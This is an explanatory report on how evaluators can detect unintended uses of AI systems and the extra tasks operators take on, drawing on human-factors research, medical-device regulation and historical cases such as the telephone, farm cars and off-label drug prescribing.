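# Detecting unintended uses and extra tasks by operators when AI systems are evaluated

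## What counts as an unintended use or an extra task?

Organisations evaluate AI systems, usually before they go into daily use, to learn how well they work and what harm they might do. Evaluators choose the test cases, test users and measures of success to fit a description of what the system is for. The people who later work with the system also try it on related tasks and take on work they previously lacked the time or means to do. Even a careful test of the planned task alone reveals nothing about either behaviour.

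The operator is the person who uses the system, such as a nurse or a pilot. Some AI companies use "operator" for the business that deploys a model, but "deployer" is clearer. The system's intended use covers the tasks, users and conditions for which the maker designed and tested it. An unintended use, or off-label use, involves a task, user group or condition outside that range, and is usually in good faith. The term "off-label" comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for patients its licence does not cover. An extra task is unplanned work that the operator takes on because of the system.

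In an invented example, a council's housing office gives its clerks an AI assistant for drafting replies to tenants' letters. One clerk pastes in forty repair requests and asks which are the most urgent. This is an unintended use because nobody checked whether the assistant can rank repairs. A second clerk finishes the day's letters by lunchtime and starts telephoning tenants who are behind with the rent. The calls are an extra task. They don't involve the assistant, which this clerk uses only as intended, but the office now has someone giving debt advice without training. A third clerk spends an hour each day checking drafts against the tenancy files because the assistant sometimes invents dates. This is also an extra task, and work of this kind, which the system itself creates and no plan lists, is called invisible work.

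The same behaviour can be both an unintended use and an extra task. If the repairs team used to decide what was urgent, the first clerk has taken over part of its job by using the system in an unintended way. It is still useful to treat the two questions separately, because they need different evidence. An unintended use shows up in the system's inputs and outputs, but an extra task may show up only in how the operator spends the day. An extra task can also do harm even if the system never makes a mistake.

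### Slips, attacks and changed data

Many other problems can occur without a change in the system's purpose. A clerk who pastes in the wrong tenant's letter has made a slip while carrying out the intended task. Someone who coaxes the assistant into revealing other tenants' details is attacking it. If a new housing law leads tenants to ask about rights that did not exist when the evaluators ran their tests, the input data have changed while the clerk's job has stayed the same. This last case is close to unintended use, because conditions are part of the intended use, but it differs in that nobody chose the change. An office that chooses to extend the assistant to commercial leases, which the maker had excluded, has put it to an unintended use.

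The word "misuse" is ambiguous here because researchers on automation already use it differently. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) distinguishes four ways people deal with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or biases their decisions. Disuse is neglect of the automation, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance.

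None of the four is the same as unintended use. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for more than a day and ran aground. They misused the system in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, though they were using it for its intended job. The clerk who has the machine rank the repairs and then checks every item against the file is using it off-label without relying on it too much. Abuse has more to do with extra tasks. Parasuraman and Riley observed that it tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation, meaning that the person gets whatever the machine leaves over. The third clerk's daily hour of checking fits that description, but the second clerk's telephone calls do not, since she chose to make them.

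Medical-device regulation has a second pair of terms, normal and abnormal use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), following the international standard, defined normal use in a draft guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), as operation according to the instructions, or according to generally accepted practice for devices that come without instructions. Under IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the usability standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, normal use includes both correct use and use errors. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit, through inattention or ignorance of the difference, which is still normal use. It is abnormal use when a hospital technician disables the alarms on a respirator because they are a nuisance.

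The IEC standard defines abnormal use as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and whose risks the maker has no further reasonable way to control through the user interface. Its examples include sabotage and reckless use. A maker may use the standard's procedure to identify abnormal use but does not have to assess or reduce the resulting risks under that procedure.

Good-faith off-label use fits badly into this scheme. A trade article from Medtec China, written about the 2015 text of the standard, describes a diabetic patient who reprograms an insulin pump and a glucose monitor so that together they regulate the insulin automatically. The patient is not following the instructions, so the use is not normal. Better encryption would have made the reprogramming harder, so the risk was within the maker's control and the use is not abnormal either. The article warns that makers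 may treat uses that fit neither category as out of scope. In answer to a reader's question, the Johner Institute instead classed off-label use as abnormal use that is also "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the legal category for unintended uses that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

The Medtec China article proposed that IEC drop the term "normal use" and confine "abnormal use" to abuse, which was roughly the position in FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The human-factors consultancy Research Collective reported that FDA revised that guidance in August 2026, adding a definition of normal use and bringing its definition of abnormal use close to IEC's. If the article's reading of the definitions is correct, FDA's guidance now has the same gap as IEC's definitions.

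AI evaluators need a separate category for good-faith unintended use. If they borrow only the two medical terms, they have to put the clerk with the repair requests in the same category as the saboteur or leave the clerk's case unclassified. FDA took a step toward such a category in its 2016 guidance, which listed uses that the manufacturer could have anticipated but did not consider among the sources of hazard.

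### A warning system that finds targets

Using a system for a job other than the planned one can matter even if the system is good at what it does. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has released a set of frameworks for testing military AI, including one on human systems integration, which concerns the fit between a system and the people who work it (CDAO, 2024). In the department's example, helicopter crews use a warning system to find targets, although it was built to help them avoid weapons on the ground.

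The system has not changed, and the alarms are the same alarms. Some invented figures show what has changed. Suppose that 2% of the sites along a route are occupied by a weapon, that the system flags 95% of the occupied sites, and that it also flags 20% of the empty ones. For 1,000 sites the results are:

| | Occupied | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 196 | 215 |
| No alarm | 1 | 784 | 785 |
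| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 215 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of occupied sites, *s* the share of those that the system flags and *f* the share of empty sites that it flags wrongly, the proportion of real alarms is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.019 / 0.215. The proportion is low even though the system flags 95% of occupied sites, because empty sites outnumber occupied ones by 49 to 1 and even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

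A crew choosing a route can tolerate a system whose alarms are real only 9% of the time. Each false alarm uses some fuel and a few minutes, and only one in 785 sites without an alarm holds a weapon. Detouring on every alarm makes sense as long as avoiding one real weapon is worth about ten needless detours. A crew using the same alarms to choose targets has to decide whether one correct strike is worth about ten wrong ones, some of which may hit people who have nothing to do with the fighting. For 90% of alarms to be real, the system would have to flag about 0.2% of the empty sites instead of 20%, reducing the false alarms from 196 to two.

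Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare a target is when they balance false alarms against misses. The designer in this example may not have made that mistake. A missed weapon can kill the crew, so accepting many false alarms to reduce misses is reasonable. But that balance makes the system poorly suited to targeting, and a better score in the avoidance test would give no assurance about its use for targeting.

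The share of alarms that are real may also differ from 9% when crews are searching for targets, because they fly where they expect to find some. If 20% of the sites there were occupied, the same system would produce 190 correct alarms and 160 false ones per 1,000 sites, so 54% of its alarms would be real. But these crews may approach from other heights and angles, where the system may detect less, and the evaluators would have to test that use to find out. A single accuracy figure does not help, because in the original example the system classifies 80% of sites correctly (803 of 1,000) whether the crew means to avoid the sites or fire at them.

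### When the model has no single intended use

The helicopter system had a purpose that a use could depart from, but it is hard to say what the purpose of a general-purpose model is, such as one behind a chat assistant. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute the difference to how developers build the two kinds of system. For a task-specific system, developers start with examples of inputs and correct answers. These examples define the task, and evaluators can hold some of them back to measure how often the finished system gets them right. The test therefore has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs to cover, and other evaluators can repeat it.

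A general-purpose language model learns mainly by filling in missing words in large amounts of text, and can then do many jobs for which nobody specifically trained it. The EU AI Act's definition, which Wang and colleagues quote, requires that a model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Because such a model has no specific purpose to test against, evaluators test broad capabilities instead, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those capabilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". Companies still use the results in release decisions and marketing, according to *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that people often discover new kinds of failure soon after a model's release, even when evaluators had tested it beforehand.

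The literal definition of unintended use excludes almost nothing when a model's maker intends it for almost anything. Counting only tested jobs as intended doesn't solve the problem, because nearly every real use would then be off-label and the term would no longer distinguish some uses from others.

One way to identify the intended use is to look at the product instead of the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reserves the term "AI system" for a model placed in an application context. At that level, someone has usually decided what the system is for. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes how health AI developers can start with standardised tests of the base model, then run product tests that depend entirely on the use case, sometimes ending in a clinical pilot or a staged release. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) likewise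 ties testing outside the laboratory to a practical use with a defined scope. Looking at the product works well for an assistant that interprets data from a fitness watch. It helps much less when an employer gives every employee a chatbot, because that product is as open-ended as the model.

In such a case, the evaluators have to choose a baseline and write it down before they observe the operators. Otherwise they have nothing to compare the operators' behaviour with during free play, the unscripted part of a test. Three documents can serve as the baseline, and they lead to different conclusions about the clerk and the repair requests.

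A usage policy sets out what the model's developer allows customers to do, mostly by listing what it forbids. It is good for identifying prohibited uses, but it does not show whether the model can do a permitted task, such as ranking repairs. Most ordinary office work is neither forbidden nor tested, so the clerk's use may not seem unusual under the policy alone.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model, describing its tests and their results. It provides evidence about the model's abilities, while the policy only states what is permitted. Poor results on a related ability would be a reason to examine the clerk's use more closely. However, developers write system cards before any particular office has connected the model to its own files and routines. The headings may also be broad. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, the safety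 report for Google's Gemini 4 covers, among other things, consumer health journeys and high-risk safety scenarios. A hospital could not tell from headings like those whether its staff may use the model to code discharge letters for billing.

The list of tested uses, with the users and conditions of each test, is the strictest of the three. It would include letter drafting by trained clerks but not ranking repairs, so an evaluator using it would immediately class the clerk's request as unintended. It has the opposite fault to the policy, because it flags many harmless departures and doesn't show which of them the maker would have been happy to support. It also leaves out uses that the maker intended but never tested. Each entry is reliable only to the extent that the test resembled the actual work.

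It makes sense to keep all three and record where a use stands on each, because a use that is permitted but untested calls for a different response from one that is forbidden. Deployers can add their own decisions. The assessment scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a process for identifying primary, secondary and inappropriate uses and telling end users about them, so someone has at least considered any secondary use on such a list.

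These documents are nearly useless for detecting extra tasks, because they describe what a model may do or has done, and the clerk telephoning tenants about their rent is not using the model. Her work has to be compared with a function allocation, which lists every task in the job and shows whether the person or the machine does it and who is responsible for it. The office has to write this list before the assistant arrives, because a month later the telephone calls may look like part of the job.

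## Why do operators give a new system more to do than was planned?

Planners usually expect a new system to make the existing work easier. The managers of the housing office expected their clerks to answer the same letters in less time, and they made no plan for the time saved. One clerk filled it with telephone calls to tenants. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have seen similar cases in hospitals, cockpits and armies, and some regard the pattern as a law.

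### The law of stretched systems

Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, states the law of stretched systems, which holds that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". People will exploit any improvement, such as a new technology, "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". A system here is a whole working unit, such as a hospital ward with its staff, machines and procedures. Woods attributes the pattern to pressure for performance and efficiency, and credits Jens Rasmussen and Larry Hirschhorn, among others, with noticing it earlier. A unit working at its limit has jobs waiting, so any time or effort a new tool saves goes into those jobs.

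His main illustration comes from Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner's 1996 study of the 1991 Gulf War, the fourth volume of *The Lessons of Modern War*. They wrote that equipment meant to reduce fatigue and simplify the operator's tasks failed, almost without exception, to lighten the load, because effective leaders push every advance to its limit. They concluded that "virtually every advance in ergonomics was exploited to ask personnel to do more", and to do it faster and in more complex ways.

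Woods replaced the military terms in this passage with general ones and remarked that it could have come from a study of health care or air traffic control. The edit makes the passage sound more general than its evidence, which comes from one short war. Rochlin and Demchak, writing on the lessons of the same war, report a caution from critics of high-technology weapons that after the first few days of air combat, much of the fighting resembled a structured training exercise. The critics were questioning how well the weapons would perform elsewhere, but their point also bears on the law, because commanders who can set the pace of a campaign are unusually free to push their equipment and crews.

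What happens after the new equipment arrives matters more to an evaluator than the law itself. Woods describes a sequence that he had worked out with Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher:

1. The new capability raises demands. The pace goes up, and parts of the work that used to be separate come to depend on one another.
2. Where the technology is clumsy, it adds difficulties of its own.
3. Practitioners adapt, because they have to meet their goals whatever the tool is like. They exploit the useful parts and work around the rest.
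4. The difficulties and the adaptations surprise the designers, who intended neither.
5. Failures occasionally break through, because the demands are too great or because an adaptation is incomplete or works only in some conditions.
6. The adaptations hide the difficulties from designers and from reviewers, who look back at a failure and put it down to human error.

The clerk who spends an hour a day checking drafts against the tenancy files is at the third step. Her letters go out with the right dates, so her manager may conclude that the assistant gets dates right and give her more letters. On a busy day she skips the check, a wrong date goes out, and the manager thinks she was careless. An evaluation that scored only the finished letters would also have credited the assistant with the correct dates, because the letters don't show the hour of checking.

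### The substitution myth

The housing office's managers assumed that the assistant would take over drafting and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Woods calls this the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task without changing the surrounding work, except to improve the results. He finds it even in sophisticated plans for dividing work between people and computers. An old example is Fitts's list, a 1951 comparison of what people and machines each do better, which designers used to assign tasks. This comparison treats people and machines as interchangeable parts. A function allocation written before the system arrives can encourage the same mistake if people expect it to describe the work afterwards.

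The rest of the work changes partly because automation needs looking after. In her paper on the ironies of automation, Bainbridge (1983) quoted an earlier observation that even highly automated electric power networks need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement. *The ironies of human factors* (2024) restates another of her ironies, that an organisation installs automatic control because it does the job more reliably than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. Forecasters in the 1970s expected information technology to make life less complex (*To automate or not to automate*), but it made many tasks more complex and introduced new types of error.

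The other reason is that a task may have served a useful purpose that nobody had listed. Lintern and Motavalli (2018), in *Healthcare information systems*, describe an automated scheduler that the US military acquired for evacuating patients from where they first received care. On large problems it produced better schedules than the staff had, with less effort. But urgent cases kept arriving, and each could divert an aircraft and its crew and upset the plans for other patients. Staff who had drawn up schedules by hand could rework a plan because they knew which resources were available and where the conflicts were. Staff using the automated system had not built up that knowledge and were poorly prepared to make changes.

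The machine would have rightly come out ahead in a test comparing the two sets of schedules. The loss appeared only when someone had to change a schedule. Lintern and Motavalli say they picked their cases to illustrate an argument, so the scheduler is evidence that substitution can go wrong in this way, but not of how often it does. The case undermines the assumption that other work will stay the same, but it doesn't involve staff taking on more, and it leaves open whether other work will grow or shrink.

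### How a tool changes its own task

In *Getting around the task-artifact cycle* (1992), the human-computer interaction researchers John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson argued that tasks and tools keep redefining each other. This process makes some growth in a system's tasks likely. A task sets requirements for a tool, and designers build the tool to meet them. Once in use, the tool makes some things possible and rules others out, so people end up with a different task, which sets new requirements. Typewriters, word processors and desktop publishing each changed office work in turn this way.

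The cycle explains the first clerk's behaviour even without a heavy workload. Before the assistant came, nobody in the office would have thought of having forty repair requests read and ranked in a minute, because no tool could do it. An evaluator who takes the test cases from the old job description will therefore miss this task, even if the description is thorough. Carroll and Rosson proposed writing scenarios of use early and listing the effects a design is assumed to have on users, including unwelcome ones, so that designers could check those assumptions.

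Their cycle does little to explain why one office changes its task while the next does not. Wanda Orlikowski, an organisation researcher, took up that question in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000), which examines appropriation, the process by which users fit a technology to their own purposes. Earlier theorists had supposed that designers build ways of working into a technology, and that users then appropriate them faithfully or unfaithfully. Orlikowski objected that a way of working exists only in what people repeatedly do with the tool. She called such a way of working a technology-in-practice, and argued that one piece of software can give rise to several.

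Her cases involved Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. Its developers used it heavily to work together and altered it as they went. Many consultants at a large firm hardly used it. The firm rewarded billable hours and individual expertise, which gave them little reason to spend time putting their knowledge into a shared database. Support staff at a software company used Notes to record customers' problems, as planned, and then began to search one another's records for solutions and help colleagues with their calls.

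On this account, how people use a tool depends on what they understand about it and what their employer rewards, as well as on its features. This explains the behavior of both the consultants and the support staff, which the law of stretched systems alone does not. The weakness is that Orlikowski explained the differences after observing them. Her account gives an evaluator good questions to ask about a workplace, but no rule for predicting new uses from the answers.

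### A new monitor in the operating theatre

In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) observed anaesthetists as they adapted to a computer system that a hospital had introduced to monitor patients' vital signs during heart surgery. They watched the anaesthetists use it in 22 heart and chest operations. In most of these, a heart-lung machine took over the patient's circulation for part of the time.

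The new system replaced four separate devices, each with its own sensor and display. It brought their readings together on one screen, where the anaesthetists could open and rearrange windows and use layers of touch-screen menus to choose how to view the data. In principle, this gave them more options than before.

The researchers used process tracing, a method for reconstructing how people handle a problem as it unfolds. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, explains it with a later study of paramedics. Researchers go through the records of a case several times, first to establish what happened and in what order, and then to find more general patterns in how people reasoned and decided. An evaluator can see from the records when in the operation a difficulty occurred, which is an advantage over a questionnaire.

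Cook and Woods found that the extra mental and physical work created by the monitor tended to cluster when the anaesthetists were already busiest. Human-factors researchers call this pattern clumsy automation, in which the machine helps most when there is little to do and gets in the way when there is a lot.

Lintern and Motavalli retell a case from heart surgery. When a surgeon lifts the heart to feel its blood vessels, the patient's blood pressure can drop very quickly, and the surgeon relies on the anaesthetist to call out the correct pressure. The old display showed a waveform, from which an anaesthetist could readily judge the pressure. The new display showed numbers by default, which encouraged people to read those instead, but the numbers updated too slowly to keep up with the changing pressure.

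The anaesthetists responded in two ways, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring and task tailoring. In system tailoring, people change the machine's set-up so they can keep working as before. The anaesthetists gave up much of the display's flexibility and kept the data in fixed positions, more like the separate devices they had lost. In task tailoring, people change their own routines to suit the machine. The anaesthetists arranged windows in quiet periods, before the demanding parts of an operation, and kept to a few familiar routes through the menus to avoid getting lost. They made these changes both individually and as a group, and in doing so lost many of the advantages that were supposed to justify the new system.

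This is good evidence for the middle of the sequence that Woods describes, where practitioners adapt to keep the work going. It is weaker evidence for the law of stretched systems, because the anaesthetists did not find new jobs for the monitor and used less of it than its designers had provided. Their extra tasks were invisible work, such as setting up the screen in advance and remembering which menus to avoid. They would have seemed reluctant or badly trained from a count of the features in use, even though they were working hard to make the monitor usable.

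Evaluators can also use such changes to learn what the work requires. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an earlier paper from the same research, suggests that studying how users tailor a system can reveal previously hidden patterns in how they handle data. For example, when anaesthetists make the effort to put readings back in fixed places, a designer can infer that they rely on finding each reading without searching.

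AHRQ PSNet's *Adapting to new technologies in the operating room* (2015), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, acknowledges that the study covers one example but goes too far in considering its lessons applicable to most new technology. Twenty-two operations are enough to show that skilled people adapt in these ways and how they do it, but not how common this is. A monitor with fewer menus might have needed much less tailoring.

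### What would count against the law?

Sanderson describes the laws in this field as proposed general truths that researchers have found to hold across many kinds of work. She advises analysts to also look for cases where the expected relationship is absent. Such cases are hard to find in published research because researchers mostly write about a new technology when it has caused trouble or changed something. They are less likely to write about an office where a tool saved an hour a day and everyone went home earlier.

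Abandoned tools, which Parasuraman and Riley class as disuse, are an obvious problem for a law about "every system". Even tools that people keep using may bring no gain to exploit. Research that Lintern and Motavalli review found little evidence that the Care Records Service, an electronic record system for the UK's National Health Service, brought its expected benefits, and one of its functions made it harder to take a patient's history.

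A defender of the law can reply that it applies only to improvements, and that a tool people neglect was not an improvement for them. This is reasonable if there is an independent way to tell whether a tool is an improvement. If the only evidence is that people exploited it, the law is true by definition. Evaluators can avoid this circularity by measuring how much time the tool saves before looking at how operators used that time.

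Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk answers *n* = 40 letters a day. Each took *t*₀ = 10 minutes before the assistant arrived and takes *t*₁ = 5 minutes now. Checking drafts and other work that the assistant itself creates takes *c* = 60 minutes a day. The time really saved is

*n*(*t*₀ − *t*₁) − *c* = 40 × 5 − 60 = 140 minutes.

The share of the saved time that new work takes up is *w* divided by 140, where *w* is the number of minutes spent on additional letters or extra tasks. If a clerk spends 105 of the 140 minutes telephoning tenants and takes the other 35 as longer breaks, the share is 75%. Taken literally, the law implies a share close to 100% in every office. If the share stayed near zero for a year in an office with plenty of unmade telephone calls, that would be clear evidence against the law.

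Subtracting the checking time is essential. If a worse assistant needed 150 minutes of checking a day and the clerk rested for the remaining 50, counting the checking as new work would give a share of 75% (150 of 200 minutes). The law would then seem to fit, even though the clerk had taken on no work other than checking for the assistant's mistakes.

Evaluators also have to decide in advance how to count improvements in quality. A clerk may use the time saved to write more careful letters, and because the law covers doing more work, doing it faster and doing it in more complex ways, almost any change except more rest could be made to fit. The workload may also have been growing anyway, so evaluators need to compare the office with similar ones that have no assistant.

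The cases better support a narrower claim, that people will put much of the time a tool saves into new work if they find that it saves them time, have other work waiting and have some reason to take it up. This claim also fits the consultants, who had little reason to share what they knew, and the anaesthetists, whose monitor took up their attention when they had none to spare. It is easier to test too, because an evaluator can check each condition before the system arrives.

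### Managers' demands and operators' initiative

The law as worded covers both managers who demand more work and operators who volunteer for it. Woods's own examples tend to involve demand from leaders. In his Gulf War example, leaders exploited each advance. He also cites the NASA report on project management that followed the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when the agency was trying to fly more missions with less money and time.

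In other cases, people act on their own initiative. There is no evidence in the heart monitor study that managers told the anaesthetists to rearrange their screens. They did it because they were responsible for patients. Office workers in a Berkeley study of AI tools took on additional work nobody had asked them to do, and drivers who go faster in a safer car have no manager. Sanderson reads the law broadly enough to cover such behaviour. She says it should alert analysts to unanticipated uses of a new technology, possibly for goals its developers did not have in mind, and to the wider consequences of those uses.

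The order of events can show whether a manager demanded the extra work or the operator thought of it. If the housing manager noticed that the letters were finished by lunchtime and set a target for collecting late rent, the telephone calls began as a demand. If the clerk was already making them when the manager found out, they began as her idea. A manager who likes the results may add the calls to the job a month later, and both people may then remember them as an instruction, so dated notes from the first weeks are better evidence than later interviews. Removing the target also helps, because calls that continue without it probably have some other motive, though habit may keep them going for a while.

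The difference also affects what a short trial can reveal. A volunteer trying out the assistant for an afternoon may well think of ranking the repair requests, since the idea comes from seeing what the tool can do. She is much less likely to start telephoning tenants about their rent, because she has no backlog and no manager watching the figures.

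## How have users changed the purpose of earlier technologies?

People have had decades to find new purposes for older technologies, much longer than a trial of an AI system lasts. Historians of the telephone and the car have worked mainly from letters, advertisements and company papers, which give little idea of how common a new use was. Researchers have been able to count how often prescription drugs are used for new purposes.

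### The telephone

Telephone companies first sold their product as a better telegraph. According to Fischer (1990), US promoters assumed that people would use the telephone as they had used the telegraph, because one descended from the other. Advertisers recommended it for passing on news, ordering groceries and sending urgent messages, according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a University of Houston radio series. Rourke (2009), in *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915*, describes a 1910 advertisement that presented the telephone as an efficient way to arrange holiday celebrations but did not suggest using it to exchange greetings.

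Customers used the telephone to chat. Telephone companies knew about this use, since they complained about frivolous calls and told people to be businesslike. One company manager surveyed the calls in 1909, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that he classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", with an average length of 7.5 minutes.

Gossip took up a larger share of the time on the lines than its share of calls. If the other calls averaged two minutes, an invented figure, gossip filled about 62% of the time (0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 minutes per call, against 0.7 × 2 = 1.4). A manager had reason to mind if customers paid the same however long they talked. Two independent companies, in Indiana and Oregon, complained that women's long conversations were hurting their business and asked state regulators to let them charge extra for each call. At the Indiana hearing, many subscribers testified that they did not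 object to the women talking as long as they wished, and the commission ruled that it could do nothing.

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but telephone companies began to promote sociable calls only in the 1920s. In 1923, 14 years after the manager's survey, Southwestern Bell decided, in a passage Rourke quotes, that it was selling "something more vital than distance, speed or accuracy" and built its advertising around the slogan "Your Voice is You". Fischer credits consumers alone with making the telephone sociable, over the industry's resistance, but money probably better explains the change in advertising. Fischer himself told Smithsonian Magazine that the companies came to realise they could make money from gossip and sociability.

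For 14 years after the survey, the company had a figure for the new use but still treated that use as waste. Evaluators can make the same mistake if their only categories for unplanned behaviour are error and abuse.

### Cars that drove farm machinery

Early car makers sold passenger vehicles, at first mostly to wealthy people in cities. Farmers also used them to power other machines. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, quote George Schmidt, a Kansas farmer who explained how to do this in a 1903 letter to a farm paper, the *Rural New Yorker*. The farmer raised the back axle on blocks, ran a belt from one wheel of the car to the wheel of another machine, and started the engine. The car could then shell corn, grind feed, saw wood or pump water. Others used their cars to run washing machines, and one rancher used a Cadillac to shear his sheep. By 1915 a farmer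 in Maine had used his car for so many jobs that the tax assessors couldn't decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery.

Skill had a lot to do with who thought of adapting cars for farm work. Many farm men had already worked with steam and stationary petrol engines, and they repaired their own machines because there were few garages. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had adapted a car this way, a farmer who used hers to pull a hay rake in 1918. A carmaker that tested the car on city drivers would probably not have seen anyone use a belt to run machinery from it.

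The makers could read about the new uses in the farm press. In 1906, three years after Schmidt's letter, the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them about these uses. Six were firmly opposed, mainly because the uses could damage the engine or the differential. The seventh, a representative of the REO company, did not approve either, but he thought farmers could save a good deal of labour if they harnessed the power properly.

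Their worry about the differential, the set of gears that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds on a bend, was sound. On the road the difference in speed is usually small. If a farmer jacks up one wheel to power a saw and leaves the other on the ground, one spins while the other stands still, which strains the gears for as long as the saw runs. A maker could have tested a car over thousands of miles of road without discovering this problem.

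Other companies sold kits to turn a car into a stationary engine as early as 1912, and many more followed in 1917, when the war had left farms short of labour and horses. Most kits took power from the crankshaft, or from the axle with both wheels raised, which protected the differential. One cost $35. Kline and Pinch also counted 22 companies that made kits for turning a car into a tractor, at prices from $97.50 to $350. The *Rural New Yorker* regularly advertised separate engines and had for years advised readers to buy one. It began to recommend the kits in 1919, by which time it was also advertising them.

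Ford's response changed over time. A 1903 photograph shows Henry Ford sawing wood with a new car, and for years the company's magazines printed stories of farmers who did their chores with a Model T. In 1916 Ford told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars into trucks. It introduced its own truck in 1917, and in 1918 it warned owners that converting their cars would void the warranty. Since the company turned against conversions at about the time it had trucks and tractors to sell, the ban is weak evidence that conversions were unsafe. Ford's early enthusiasm also shows that "the maker's intention" can be too simple a phrase, because a company may advertise a use that its competitors condemn and later condemn it too.

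New products eventually did more than the threats to stop farmers from using cars to grind grain or plough. Farmers bought tractors and pickup trucks, which manufacturers had designed partly in response to what farmers were doing with cars, and by the early 1950s they had stopped using cars for this work. Manufacturers had known about the practice for most of its roughly fifty years.

Nobody knows how common it was for farmers to repurpose their cars. In interviews from 1994 and 1995, seven of 23 farm families in New York State recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, pickup truck or source of power. That 30% counts neighbours' cars as well as the families' own, and it relies on memories many decades old. A 1929 survey of 538 prosperous farms in Minnesota found that families used their cars about equally for farm and family purposes, but it did not mention using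 belts to run machinery from a car. Two-thirds of these farms had a stationary engine, so perhaps they did not need the car for power. "Farm purposes" may also have been the narrowest category the survey used, in which case sawing wood with a car would have been counted together with carrying milk.

### Prescription drugs

The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but doctors in the United States may prescribe it for others. Dartmouth Medical School (2006) announced what is believed to be the first estimate of how often they do so that draws on a sizeable database. The estimate appears in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006).

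A study of off-label prescribing covered the 100 most-used drugs and 60 others chosen at random from those in common use. It used a nationally representative 2001 survey by the data company IMS Health to identify the diagnoses for which doctors had prescribed each drug. It then classed each combination of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) reported that 150 million of an estimated 725 million prescriptions, or 21%, were off-label. Of the off-label prescriptions, 73% had little or no scientific support (95% confidence interval 61% to 84%).

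Off-label use and the support for it varied widely between kinds of drug. Off-label use made up 46% of the use of heart drugs and 46% of the use of anticonvulsants, which doctors mainly use to treat epilepsy. For psychiatric drugs, 96% of the off-label use had limited or no support. Diabetes drugs were the only group in which supported off-label use was at least as common as unsupported use. A use can lack support because nobody has studied it well enough, so the drug may still work for that condition.

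*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues, 2016) used better records and also looked at harm. The study followed 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec who started 151,305 courses of drugs between 2005 and 2009. Their doctors entered the reason for each prescription and, later, the outcome of the treatment in an electronic record system. The researchers tracked each prescription until the patient stopped taking the drug, the treatment ended or the study closed at the end of 2010. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 17,847 of the prescriptions were off-label.

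| | United States, 2001 | Quebec, 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 725 million (estimate) | 151,305 |
| Off-label | 21% | 11.8% |
| Off-label prescriptions without strong support | 73% | 80.9% |
| Unsupported off-label use as a share of all prescriptions | 15% | 9.5% |

The lower rate in Quebec doesn't show that off-label prescribing had declined. The American survey covered 160 common drugs and office-based doctors of all kinds, while the Canadian records covered only new prescriptions from primary care, and specialists may well prescribe off-label more often. Both studies found that most off-label use lacked good evidence.

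Eguale and colleagues found 3,484 adverse drug events, or cases where a drug harmed a patient. The rate was 19.7 per 10,000 months of off-label treatment and 12.5 per 10,000 months of on-label treatment, a difference of about one event every 1,400 months. Part of the gap comes from differences between patients. For instance, people who took eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of people who took one or two, according to *BEWARE*, a McGill University press release about the study. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that the rate was 44% higher in off-label use (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%).

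The researchers then divided off-label use by the strength of the evidence behind it. Off-label use without strong evidence had a rate 54% higher than on-label use (interval 37% to 72% higher). With strong evidence, the rate was 10% higher (interval 12% lower to 38% higher). The researchers describe this last result as the same risk as on-label use, but the data can't establish that, because only about 3,400 prescriptions fell into that group and the interval includes a substantial increase. Still, the pattern suggests that a lack of strong evidence matters more than whether a use is off-label.

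It is less clear whether the off-label prescriptions caused the extra harm. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, an outside expert, Dreischulte, pointed out that patients who receive drugs off-label are likely to be more vulnerable already. That may be why companies left them out of the trials. Researchers can adjust only for vulnerabilities that appear in the records, so the patients' condition may account for some of the 44%.

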